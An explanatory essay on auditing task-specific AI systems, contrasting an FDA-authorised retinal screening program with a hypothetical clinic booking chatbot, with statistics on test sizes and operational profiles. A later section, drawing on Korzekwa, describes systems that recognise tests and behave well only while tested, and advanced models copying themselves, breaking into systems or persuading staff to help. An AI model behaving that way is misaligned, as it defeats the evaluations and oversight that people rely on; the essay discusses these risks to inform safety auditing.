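# Auditing task-specific AI systems in deployment: why a narrow scope makes safety easier to evaluate, and where that stops

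## What a task-specific AI system is and what an audit of one checks

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems have one stated job, such as finding signs of disease in photographs of the eye. Others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, have no particular job. Developers train these models on vast collections of text, and people use them to write letters, explain contracts or fix computer code. Many safety engineers and AI policy researchers hold that systems with one stated job are easier to evaluate for safety. A tester who knows what a system is for can say what would count as a failure and try the system on the sort of inputs it will receive. If a system has no stated use, a tester can't list all the possible failures or inputs.

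Two systems that a clinic might buy show what the claim covers. The first is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It checks photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy), and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first such system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The second is a hypothetical but typical chatbot that books, moves and cancels appointments on the clinic's website. A supplier built it on a language model from a large AI company.

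### Two meanings of "narrow"

IDx-DR analyzes four photographs, two of each eye, and returns one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or images too poor to judge. One of its algorithms checks image quality and several others look for particular lesions, but no input can make the program return anything other than these three outputs. A model like this, which learned one task and cannot do others, is called a single-task model.

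The chatbot's language model is general-purpose and can discuss insulin well. The supplier restricts it to one job with written instructions that precede every conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on which databases the software may open, and perhaps further training on booking dialogues (fine-tuning). The result is a confined application. Both products are task-specific systems in the everyday sense that each is offered for one stated use.

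Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, define the category differently. They say evaluations of task-specific systems have a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results. They exclude systems like the chatbot, because they classify a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task. They argue that fine-tuning adjusts a working model but leaves in place the internal representation that lets it do many things. A developer who wants a single-task model to do a new task usually has to rebuild it.

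A clinic manager buying a chatbot has some reason to care little about the model it was built on if the supplier restricts the chatbot through permissions. If its account can only read and write the appointment calendar, no conversation can change a prescription, and an engineer can check that limit without knowing anything about language models. Instructions and filters are weaker. They make the chatbot less likely to write something wrong about a prescription, and testing is needed to measure how much less likely.

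### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a measurement, such as running a program on 500 photographs and counting its mistakes. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system assesses it against stated criteria. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the test inside the audit, and separates audits of a model from audits of an application or of a company's governance. For the chatbot, a model-level evaluation tests the language model by itself, while an application-level evaluation tests the whole product, including the calendar and filters.

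Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt with how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The paper compares AI auditing with aviation, where an audit has an independent external auditor, a standard to audit against, and evidence at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, adds that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria, because a company that chooses the test influences the result.

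IDx-DR partly meets these conditions. Its developer, IDx, ran the trial, but an outside reading centre supplied the correct diagnoses, and the FDA reviewed the results against thresholds it had discussed with the company beforehand. The trial was an evaluation, and the FDA's review brings it close to an audit.

### Auditing the retinal model

An audit has seven steps: state the intended use, list the harms, choose measures and pass marks, gather representative cases with known answers, run the test, report the results by subgroup, and state the conditions under which they hold. US law requires most of these steps for retinal software. The requirements, in *Title 21* of the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), include a hazard analysis, tests under the expected conditions of use, and a confidence interval for every performance figure.

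The FDA's account of its decision on IDx-DR, *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, states the program's intended use in two sentences. Health care providers may use it to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, with one camera, the Topcon NW400. A longer list of all the conditions under which a system is meant to work is called an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a car that can drive safely on a highway in clear weather, which doesn't show that it can do so on city streets or in a storm. For IDx-DR, the domain includes well-focused colour photographs of particular parts of the retina.

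The risk table in the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists three risks: a false alarm can lead to unnecessary procedures, a missed case can delay treatment, and a camera operator can fail to supply usable pictures. The agency then weighed how bad each would be. It judged a missed case less dangerous than it might seem, because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening gives further chances to catch it.

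The list should also include harm the program may do even when it meets its specification, which Khlaaf insists is part of safety. For example, eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. It still met its specification, since it looks only for retinopathy. A patient who took the result to mean that their eyes were healthy could still lose their sight, so the label warns that the program does not screen for glaucoma.

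Two measures carry most of the weight:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags: true positives divided by true positives plus missed cases.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears: true negatives divided by true negatives plus false alarms.

An auditor needs both sensitivity and specificity, because a program that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless. IDx had to set its pass marks, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, before seeing the results, because a developer who already has the results can always choose pass marks that those results meet.

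Testers commonly draw the cases from held-out data, meaning examples with known answers that the developer kept out of training, such as 1,000 graded photographs that the model has never processed. IDx went further by locking its software and then enrolling 900 new patients at ten primary care clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then imaged the same patients with a different camera that covered more of the retina. Three expert readers, who did not see the software's output, settled each diagnosis by majority vote.

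In the clinics, the program's sensitivity was ten percentage points lower than the 97% an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the gap to a more demanding reference standard, worse photographs and a less selected group of patients. Only some of the drop therefore reflects poorer performance by the software, and the rest comes from a harder test.

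The program flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 patients without it, a specificity of 89.5%. After adjusting for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The true sensitivity could therefore be slightly below the pass mark, and a larger trial would have narrowed the range.

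Those figures leave out patients for whom the program gave no answer. There were 33 of these with a complete expert reading, and ten of them had the disease. Counting the ten as missed cases would lower sensitivity to about 83%, while counting them as caught would raise it to about 88%. For the same software, the right figure depends on whether the clinic retests or refers such patients, as the label's instructions require, or sends them home.

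Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity or clinic on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 patients in the analysis were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had retinopathy, which is too few to estimate sensitivity for that group. Other products have been tested on much larger samples. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading*, ran eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. Chaudhry, Chandrasekaran and Rudnicka (2026), in *Response to letter*, describe performance in that study as equitable across ethnic groups. Sensitivity for referable disease in the same study ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% depending on the vendor, so one system's result should not be treated as a pass or fail for retinal AI as a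 whole.

The last step, stating the conditions under which the audit's results hold, determines how far the clinic can rely on them. One condition is the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. In the trial, 73% of the patients whom IDx-DR flagged had the disease. About a quarter of all participants had it, in part because the trial sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. In a clinic where one patient in twenty has it, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 44 correct flags and 99 false alarms per thousand patients, so roughly three flags in ten would be right. The profile also includes patients whom the designers may have considered less carefully. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* reports that 7.8% of patients could not be analysed with IDx-DR because images were missing; the program needs two pictures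 of each eye, and some patients have only one eye.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions in the test and those the system now meets. A different model, which looks for glaucoma, learned from photographs of Chinese patients and caught 95.6% of referable cases in that population. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* reports that it caught 33.3% in patients in the United Kingdom. Its specificity rose from 92.0% to 97.4%, which suggests that part of the problem may have been a cut-off that didn't suit the new patients. An auditor who reported only the Chinese results, without naming the population, would have misled a British clinic.

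Developers can change the conditions too. The rule for retinal software requires a protocol that states how large a technical change must be before it could affect safety or effectiveness. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how Digital Diagnostics, the company behind an improved version of the retinal system, paired it with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. The earlier result applied only to the old camera, so the company enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023.

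### Where the chatbot makes the steps harder

The description of the clinic's chatbot easily meets the requirements of the first step. "Books, moves and cancels appointments for registered patients" is as clear as anything the FDA wrote about retinopathy. But it limits only what the clinic promises, not the messages the chatbot receives. IDx-DR takes photographs and rejects the poor ones, while patients can type anything into the chatbot, and sooner or later one will say that his chest hurts.

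This makes the list of harms longer and less certain. Some harms follow from the job, such as cancelling the wrong person's appointment or showing one patient's details to another, and an auditor can find them by working through the booking process. Others come from the language model's remaining abilities. It might respond to a message about a feverish child by suggesting a dose, or tell the man with chest pain to rest. The application is supposed to refuse or redirect such messages, which are called out-of-scope requests. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for every intended use of a general-purpose model. For the clinic, that assessment would settle which mistakes matter most, but it would not give the auditor a complete list of what people may ask.

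Bookings and refusals have to be measured differently. The auditor can score a booking by checking whether the calendar shows the slot the patient wanted. To score refusals, the auditor needs the share of out-of-scope requests the chatbot turns away and the share of in-scope requests it accepts, two rates that resemble sensitivity and specificity. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good refusal, since two reviewers could easily mark the same reply differently. The man with chest pain, for example, needs an emergency number more than a polite apology. The retinal trial had an established severity scale and a reading centre to settle disagreements over grading, but the clinic would have to write its own marking guide.

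Test cases are also harder to gather. Old telephone records can supply realistic bookings, but they may not reflect what people will write to a chatbot, and each message a patient writes depends on the chatbot's earlier replies. An audit needs to check whether the same input gives the same result. In a side study of IDx-DR, operators repeated the whole imaging procedure ten times on each of 24 people, and for 23 of them every usable set of pictures gave the same answer. Language models, by contrast, usually choose their words with some randomness, so one correct reply is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Wang and colleagues add that prompting and fine-tuning can make one model behave quite differently on seemingly the same task. If a supplier rewrites the chatbot's instructions after the audit, the audit's results may no longer apply.

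The field mostly produces tests of the language model alone, and these do not fill the gap. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and co-authors in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and 3% to the full system. Subgroup results may be missing if the clinic does not record which patients write in a second language.

An audit's result applies to the version of the system that was tested. IDx could lock its software before the trial because it controlled all of it, but the clinic and its supplier control only the outer layers of the chatbot. Davis and colleagues give an example of this kind of dependence. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo noticed at once, but a clinic might not notice if its AI company replaced one version of a model with another, and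 might go on citing its old audit for months.

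## The argument that safety can be tested only for a stated use

The company that supplies the clinic chatbot's language model probably tests each new version before releasing it. Several lawyers, computer scientists and safety engineers argue that those tests can't replace the clinic's own audit, because nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what it will be used for.

In its modest form, the argument is that a stated use makes a system easier to test, and most critics accept that. The stronger claim is that tests of a model apart from any use can't establish that it is safe, however careful they are. Critics object to this because some dangers come from the model itself, and some may arise before anyone has put the model to use.

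### Target, scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues trace the advantage of task-specific systems to the way developers build them. Developers train a model on examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph of a retina with its diagnosis, then check the model's answers on examples that were not used in training. This gives the evaluation a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results, and they argue that general-purpose models lack all three.

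A targeted evaluation measures how well a model does the task it was trained for. For IDx-DR, that task is detecting more than mild retinopathy. Language models are trained mainly to predict missing or upcoming words, and how well they do that doesn't matter to a clinic. Testers therefore measure general abilities such as reasoning, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous". For example, a model that does well on medical exam questions may still cancel the wrong patient's blood test.

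Scope is the range of inputs and uses that a test has to cover. For IDx-DR, the inputs are photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with one type of camera, so an auditor can ask whether the sample included enough older patients or early cases. A language model accepts any text, and often images and speech, so a tester with a million prompts can't easily say what share of future use they represent. The AI company could sample from its own records, but the mix of tasks would change whenever a customer used the model for a new one.

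An evaluation is reproducible if independent evaluators who use the same inputs, correct answers and measures get the same result. A second laboratory with the IDx-DR trial's photographs, diagnoses and locked software should get the same sensitivity. But two laboratories testing the same language model may give it different instructions and, in effect, test different systems. Running each prompt many times averages out the randomness in the model's wording but doesn't settle which instructions they should use.

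The chatbot regains part of each property. An auditor can check whether a booking is in the calendar, the clinic can list the requests it wants the chatbot to handle, and the supplier has already chosen the instructions.

Testing even a single-task model requires human judgement. In the IDx-DR trial, both the correct diagnoses and the pass marks depended on it, although Wang and colleagues describe the target of a task-specific evaluation as self-evident. If a model is trained to find retinopathy, an auditor knows what to count, but someone still has to decide how many missed cases to tolerate.

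### Why the same output can be safe in one place and harmful in another

A test of the model alone also leaves out the people and institutions around it. Wang and colleagues call this omission the framing trap, a term from earlier work by Selbst and others.

Suppose a language model writes that a mild fever usually passes within a few days. That is harmless to an adult with a cold who reads it on a general chat site. On the clinic's website, the reader may be the parent of a newborn, who would previously have phoned a receptionist trained to ask the baby's age. A test that scores only the sentence would give it the same mark in both places, even though the risk is different.

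The IDx-DR trial largely avoided the trap because the company knew where the software would run and could include the clinics' own staff and ordinary patients in the test. Wang and colleagues think that evaluators of a general-purpose model can hardly avoid it, since every use brings different users, habits and goals. They apply the point to California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". In their view, such an assessment can't show where harm will occur if it leaves out how people and organisations will use the model.

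Safety engineers have long assessed machines in their context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety work and uses "upstream" for safety work on a general-purpose model. It gives the example of a humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, who need above all to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

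Engineers do sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used. The car industry's standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". One of the three had advised on a case like this, a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone, or to the axle and both front wheels. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more work than analysing one actual car, and a language model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor can.

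The usual methods for finding hazards also depend on a stated function. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers take each thing a system should do and ask what would happen if it did nothing, acted when it shouldn't, did too much, or did something else. Applied to the chatbot, these prompts quickly produce a useful list:

- The chatbot confirms an appointment that never reaches the calendar.
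- It cancels an appointment that nobody asked it to cancel.
- It books the right time with the wrong doctor.

Each item is a departure from a known job. McDermid and colleagues observe that looking for deviations works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for engineers to say what the system is deviating from. They say further research is needed on how the method would carry over to general-purpose models.

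Context also changes what a bad test result means. Traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer. In the model evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) succeeded tens of percent of the time. They say that the gap looks enormous, but that whether the risk is acceptable depends on the use. If a chatbot can only read and write the calendar, a successful jailbreak might produce rude text. The same success rate would be intolerable in software that sets the dose on a syringe pump.

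### Writing the use down

Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors draw up an operational design domain for AI systems in general, as carmakers do for self-driving cars. Without one, she argues, assessing the safety of a general model is intractable, because every possible application brings its own risks. She points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. She considers it unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to test general models on every conceivable task.

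Road types and weather don't apply to a chatbot, so she replaces them with five categories. An assessor records the application; the users and other people involved; the "vector", meaning the part of the system that could lead to harm, such as the training data or the interface; protected characteristics, such as race, disability and language; and the assets at stake, such as data. The assessor then works through combinations of these and rates how severe and how likely each hazard is.

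One of her entries concerns software that looks for skin cancer. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. If the training data contains too few pictures of darker skin, the software may classify a cancer as harmless. She rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood. The assessor proposes a remedy, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no unacceptable risk remains.

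For the chatbot, combining "language" with "interface" might lead an assessor to think of a patient who asks in Polish to move an appointment and loses it instead. An auditor who started with the language model's benchmark scores could easily miss that case. The five categories can prompt an assessor, but somebody still has to think of each hazard, so the list may be incomplete.

The likelihoods are a weaker part of the scheme, as Khlaaf acknowledges. Engineers often know how frequently a valve or a resistor fails, but they can't work out a machine-learning model's failure rate from its design, which determines how the model learns but not what it will learn. She leaves estimating the likelihoods to other work. Her method can therefore show a clinic where to test, but somebody still has to run the tests to learn how often the chatbot fails.

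### Misuse, and the case for safeguards in the model

The argument so far has concerned systems that fail at their job. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) extend it to people who deliberately misuse a model that works well. They write that, with few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked or answered at the level of the model alone.

The argument's main example is phishing emails. Such an email might tell an employee that a project deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary office correspondence, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The defences that work, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, operate outside the model.

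They find the same pattern in disinformation. A model that refused every request to write something false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They exclude the harm people suffer by relying on poor medical or legal advice, and say it makes sense to study models to understand that harm. The man who tells the clinic's chatbot about his chest pain isn't misusing anything, so the phishing example shows little about his case, and the framing trap is the better argument there.

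Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or its deployment. He wrote that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either one don't help.

O'Keefe is asking where a safeguard belongs, which is a separate question from where someone can show that a system is safe. A carmaker can fit better brakes without knowing where the buyer will drive. Similarly, an AI company that trains its model not to suggest medicine doses for infants adds some protection to every product built on it, including those whose suppliers never considered infants. The clinic would still have to test how well that protection works in its own chatbot.

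A correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay brings the two positions closer. They originally listed intimate images made without a person's consent as an exception, content that a model could identify as harmful. They withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, and accept that developers can try to enforce this in the model. The loss to people with legitimate requests is bearable, whereas a ban on writing emails would make the model useless for much ordinary work. On this reasoning, a safeguard can belong in the model even when the model lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, if refusing the harmless ones causes little loss. A developer can estimate that loss for a whole class of requests without choosing a particular application.

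They also fully accept some exceptions. Child sexual abuse imagery, for example, is harmful whoever asks for it, so testing whether a model produces it gives a meaningful safety result even without a stated use.

### Harm before release, or outside the intended domain

A test for a stated use usually happens once a developer has a finished system to offer. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is too late for advanced AI, and that the tests may be unreliable anyway.

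His doubts about reliability apply to narrow systems too. A programmer once evolved a program to classify images, and after about an hour its score was suspiciously good. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the program was classifying them by how long each took to arrive. Testing it on held-out images from the same databases would have produced the same high score. A retinal model could learn a similar shortcut if most of the diseased eyes in its training data were photographed with one hospital's camera. Testing IDx-DR on new patients at ten clinics offered some protection, since a shortcut that worked in a laboratory dataset would probably have failed there.

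Another of Korzekwa's examples is harder to guard against. A researcher simulating evolving digital organisms wanted to remove any mutation that made them reproduce faster. He paused the simulation at each mutation and measured the mutant's reproduction in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing during the test, then resumed afterwards. Korzekwa expects that an AI system whose goals conflict with people's interests would have a similar incentive to behave well during tests. A precise statement of intended use doesn't help if the system can tell when somebody is testing it.

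Korzekwa also expects advanced systems to cause harm during development. A model with internet access might copy itself or break into other systems, and one without it might persuade an employee to help. Product safety rules prevent harm by requiring a check before a system gets access to the world, but Korzekwa is worried about systems that take access without permission. A list of hazards within an operational design domain would omit this hazard.

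Korzekwa's point about development matters little for IDx-DR, which can only return a result on retinal photographs. For the most capable general-purpose models, it is a serious objection to the strong form of the argument, because testing only finished applications would miss harm that occurred before any existed. Korzekwa still thinks product rules may be a useful part of a larger approach.

Wang and colleagues address the same concern. They generally want regulators to target uses and consequences, because technical measures such as the computing power used in training are poor guides to harm. A computing threshold may cover a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads misinformation. But they allow rules aimed at the technology itself on three conditions: rules about its use are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits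 of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. The main catastrophic risks they consider are help with biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems. They compare both with nuclear accidents, where it would be too late to act once the damage appeared.

Even for weapons, they would assess more than the model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill as well as information, and regulators already control some of these. Testing what the model can explain covers only the information. AI might also make the other requirements easier to meet, for instance by finding a method that uses uncontrolled materials, so they recommend checking each requirement again as models improve.

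McDermid and colleagues fit such dangers into existing engineering practice. Aircraft engineers plan for "particular risks", single events with effects across the whole design. When an engine breaks apart, for example, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. McDermid and colleagues propose treating dangerous model capabilities, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), similarly. They admit nobody yet has a systematic method for tracing the effects of such risks in AI.

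Another reply is to define context more broadly. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a researcher who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, takes the principle that safety is a property of systems and applies it to loss of control. On this view, a laboratory where a company trains a model is also a place of use, with staff, network permissions and monitoring that an auditor can examine. This keeps safety tied to context, but the audit has to start long before the clinic buys the system.

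### Auditing in layers

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) consider the objection that auditors should examine only applications, and call it a false dichotomy. They propose three kinds of audit, and the clinic's chatbot would benefit from each.

In a governance audit, external auditors review how the AI company manages risk, what records it keeps of training data and design choices, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The proposal gives them access to staff and internal documents, which a clinic could not obtain for itself. Some faults are easiest to fix at this level. Researchers found that commercial software for identifying gender from photographs was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies improved it soon after the findings were published. Mökander and colleagues take the quick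 repair as a sign that the main fault was poor risk management, since an inherent technical limit would have taken longer to overcome.

A model audit tests the language model before other companies adapt it. One proposal is to test characteristics that relate to a definite risk, carry over predictably into applications, and can be measured with existing tools, such as performance, robustness and the security of training data. Some image generators, for example, memorise pictures from their training data, and an attacker can recover them. If a clinic's chatbot used a model that had memorised private messages in this way, the clinic could not remove them, and it might never find out unless someone had tested the model before it reached the clinic.

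An application audit examines the finished product for its intended function and continues after release. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for what might go wrong. They recommend risk audits for the company and the model, because nobody could write a standard that covers most of the harms a general-purpose model might do. They recommend compliance audits for the application, which has a stated use to check against. This division supports much of Wang and colleagues' argument.

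The scheme relies on model results carrying over predictably, which Wang and colleagues doubt. A model's truthfulness score comes from fixed questions, so it can't show how the model will respond ten messages into a confused conversation, whether a patient can check the reply, or what the receptionist does when the chatbot hands over a call. An instruction that makes one model more careful may have little effect on another, so the supplier would have to retest the chatbot's safeguards after changing models, even if the new model scored higher.

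Model audits are still useful to whoever tests the application. Suppose the supplier uses one language model to write the chatbot's replies and a second copy to filter them. Both copies may misclassify the same dangerous reply as harmless, so that the first writes it and the second lets it through. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data. An application auditor who assumed that the filter was independent would overestimate its protection. The AI company has the facts needed to correct that mistake.

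McDermid and colleagues suggest combining the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. One part would cover the general-purpose model, another the model as adapted for its purpose, and a third the whole system, including human oversight. For the clinic, the AI company's tests would support the first part, and the supplier and the clinic would need to provide the evidence for the other two.

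### What the argument takes for granted

The case for testing a system against a stated use assumes that someone can state the use, that the system will stay within it, and that the use will not change.

Stating the use is easy for IDx-DR, and fairly easy for a chatbot that manages appointments. It would be much harder if the clinic bought an "assistant for staff" that drafted letters, summarised records and answered questions. An auditor couldn't tell from that phrase which inputs to test or what would count as a failure, so the product would be almost as hard to test as the bare model. A company may also choose vague wording to attract more customers, or narrow wording to reduce what it has to test. The incentive to choose narrow wording matters in the European Union, where the AI Act ties duties to the provider's stated purpose.

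Whether a system stays within its stated use depends partly on how the developer confines it. For a chatbot that relies on instructions and filters, this has to be tested by experiment. People can also use a system outside its stated use. If a nurse runs IDx-DR on a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy, the software will work as designed, but its label excludes that patient.

Uses also change while the software stays the same. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car developed for French roads would be safe in Germany. To find out, engineers would have to check whether the two countries' road signs match, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. A move from the United States to the United Kingdom raises the same questions. A one-time audit can't detect later changes, which is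 partly why Mökander and colleagues want audits of applications to continue after release.

A change of use can also be harder to notice than a move abroad. If the clinic closes its telephone line, the chatbot will handle the same requests with the same software, but patients who used to ring when the chatbot confused them will have no other way to book.

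## What tests and proofs can establish when inputs are bounded

Closing the telephone line would change who writes to the clinic's chatbot and what they ask for. An auditor who tested the chatbot before the change knows how many cases were tested and how many failed. With fairly simple mathematics, the auditor can work out what those counts establish and how much of it still holds when the mix of requests changes. For a few very small systems, engineers can go further and prove that a particular failure never happens.

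### How large a failure-free test has to be

Suppose the clinic wants evidence that its chatbot mishandles fewer than one booking request in 1,000. The auditor tests it on n requests drawn at random from real use and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of handling all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass a test of 100 without an error about 90% of the time, so a clean result on 100 requests is weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

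By convention, the auditor wants a chatbot that bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). For p = 0.001 this is 2,994.2, so the chatbot must handle 2,995 test requests without a failure. Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a chatbot with a failure rate of p or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot is good. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests with no failures.

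Good systems often fail the test too. A chatbot that failed once in 2,000 requests, half the failure rate the clinic asked for, would pass only about 22% of the time. An auditor could allow one failure instead, but would then need a longer test of about 4,740 cases and would have to choose this option before seeing the results.

The test cases need to be independent of each other and representative of real use. Ten rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than one, because a chatbot that handles the first will probably handle the rest. If the supplier's staff write the test requests, they may leave out the muddled ones that patients send. A stated use helps most with this second problem, because the clinic can draw a sample from its own booking records.

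Collecting enough cases can also be expensive. To show that a retinal program misses fewer than one diseased patient in 1,000, a company would need 2,995 patients with the disease. If the disease were as common as in the IDx-DR trial, where 198 of 819 patients had it, the company would have to enrol about 12,400 people. In a clinic where one patient in twenty has the disease, it would need about 60,000. The IDx-DR trial could be much smaller because its pass mark for sensitivity was 85%.

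A clinic may still expect too much from a test with no failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. The same rule applies to numbers of requests. If the clinic handles 60 a day, its 2,995 test cases amount to about fifty days of use, so it should expect a roughly even chance of a failure in the next fifty days.

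### More uses, and combinations of them

Suppose the supplier wants to sell the same chatbot for nine more jobs, including repeat prescriptions and test results, and claims a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each. Demonstrating this separately for all ten jobs takes 29,950 cases, and for a hundred jobs it takes 299,500.

Even those totals are too low if the supplier wants to claim that every use meets the limit. If all ten uses were just over the limit, each would have a 5% chance of passing its test, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. To keep that chance to 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% among the ten tests. Each test then needs 5,296 cases, or 52,960 in total. For a hundred uses, the total is about 760,000.

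A single test of 2,995 requests, drawn from all ten uses in their real proportions, is enough to check the average failure rate, but it may leave a rare use almost untested. If prescriptions make up 1% of requests, the test will include about 30 of them, and 30 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. The pooled test would be reasonable if every mistake did similar harm, but a wrong prescription can do far more harm than a wrong appointment time, so the clinic should want the separate test.

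For general-purpose systems, multiplying by the number of uses may not be enough. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that people can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through poetry in Latin. He describes the possible tasks as a space with many dimensions and argues that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. If an auditor divides each dimension into ten levels and tests one case for every combination, three dimensions require 1,000 cases and nine require a billion.

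Single-task systems have this problem too. Burden counts even maze-solving and chess as vast spaces. Retinal photographs vary in focus, brightness, angle, the patient's age and the kind of damage. Inputs to a narrow task vary along fewer dimensions, and specialists can often name them.

A failure-free test on 2,995 randomly sampled cases puts an upper bound on the average failure rate however varied the inputs are, so its formula needs no term for the number of input dimensions. The auditor still needs coverage to find out where the failures lie. Burden imagines a chess program that can beat the world champion yet lose to an amateur. A good overall win rate could hide a group of opponents against whom it plays badly.

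His remedy is to measure what makes a case difficult and how much difficulty the system can handle, such as the largest maze it reliably solves. Unlike a percentage score, that size shouldn't change when the test contains more hard mazes. He acknowledges that this takes a good understanding of how difficulty affects performance, which is often missing. For retinal software, image quality is an obvious source of difficulty to measure first.

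### When the mix of inputs changes

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each type of input, weighted by that type's share of all inputs. These shares make up the operational profile, which can change while the software stays the same.

Here is an invented retinal program, tested on scans from patients who all have the disease, so that every failure is a missed case:

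| Type of scan | Miss rate | Share in the test | Share at a new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 98% | 80% |
| Poor | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| **All scans: miss rate** | | **0.69%** | **2.4%** |

In the test, clear scans contribute 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.49 percentage points, to the overall miss rate, and poor scans contribute 0.02 × 10%, or 0.20 points. At the new clinic, clear scans contribute 0.40 points and poor scans contribute 2.00. The overall miss rate is therefore about three and a half times as high, 2.40% instead of 0.69%, even though the program performs exactly as before on both types of scan.

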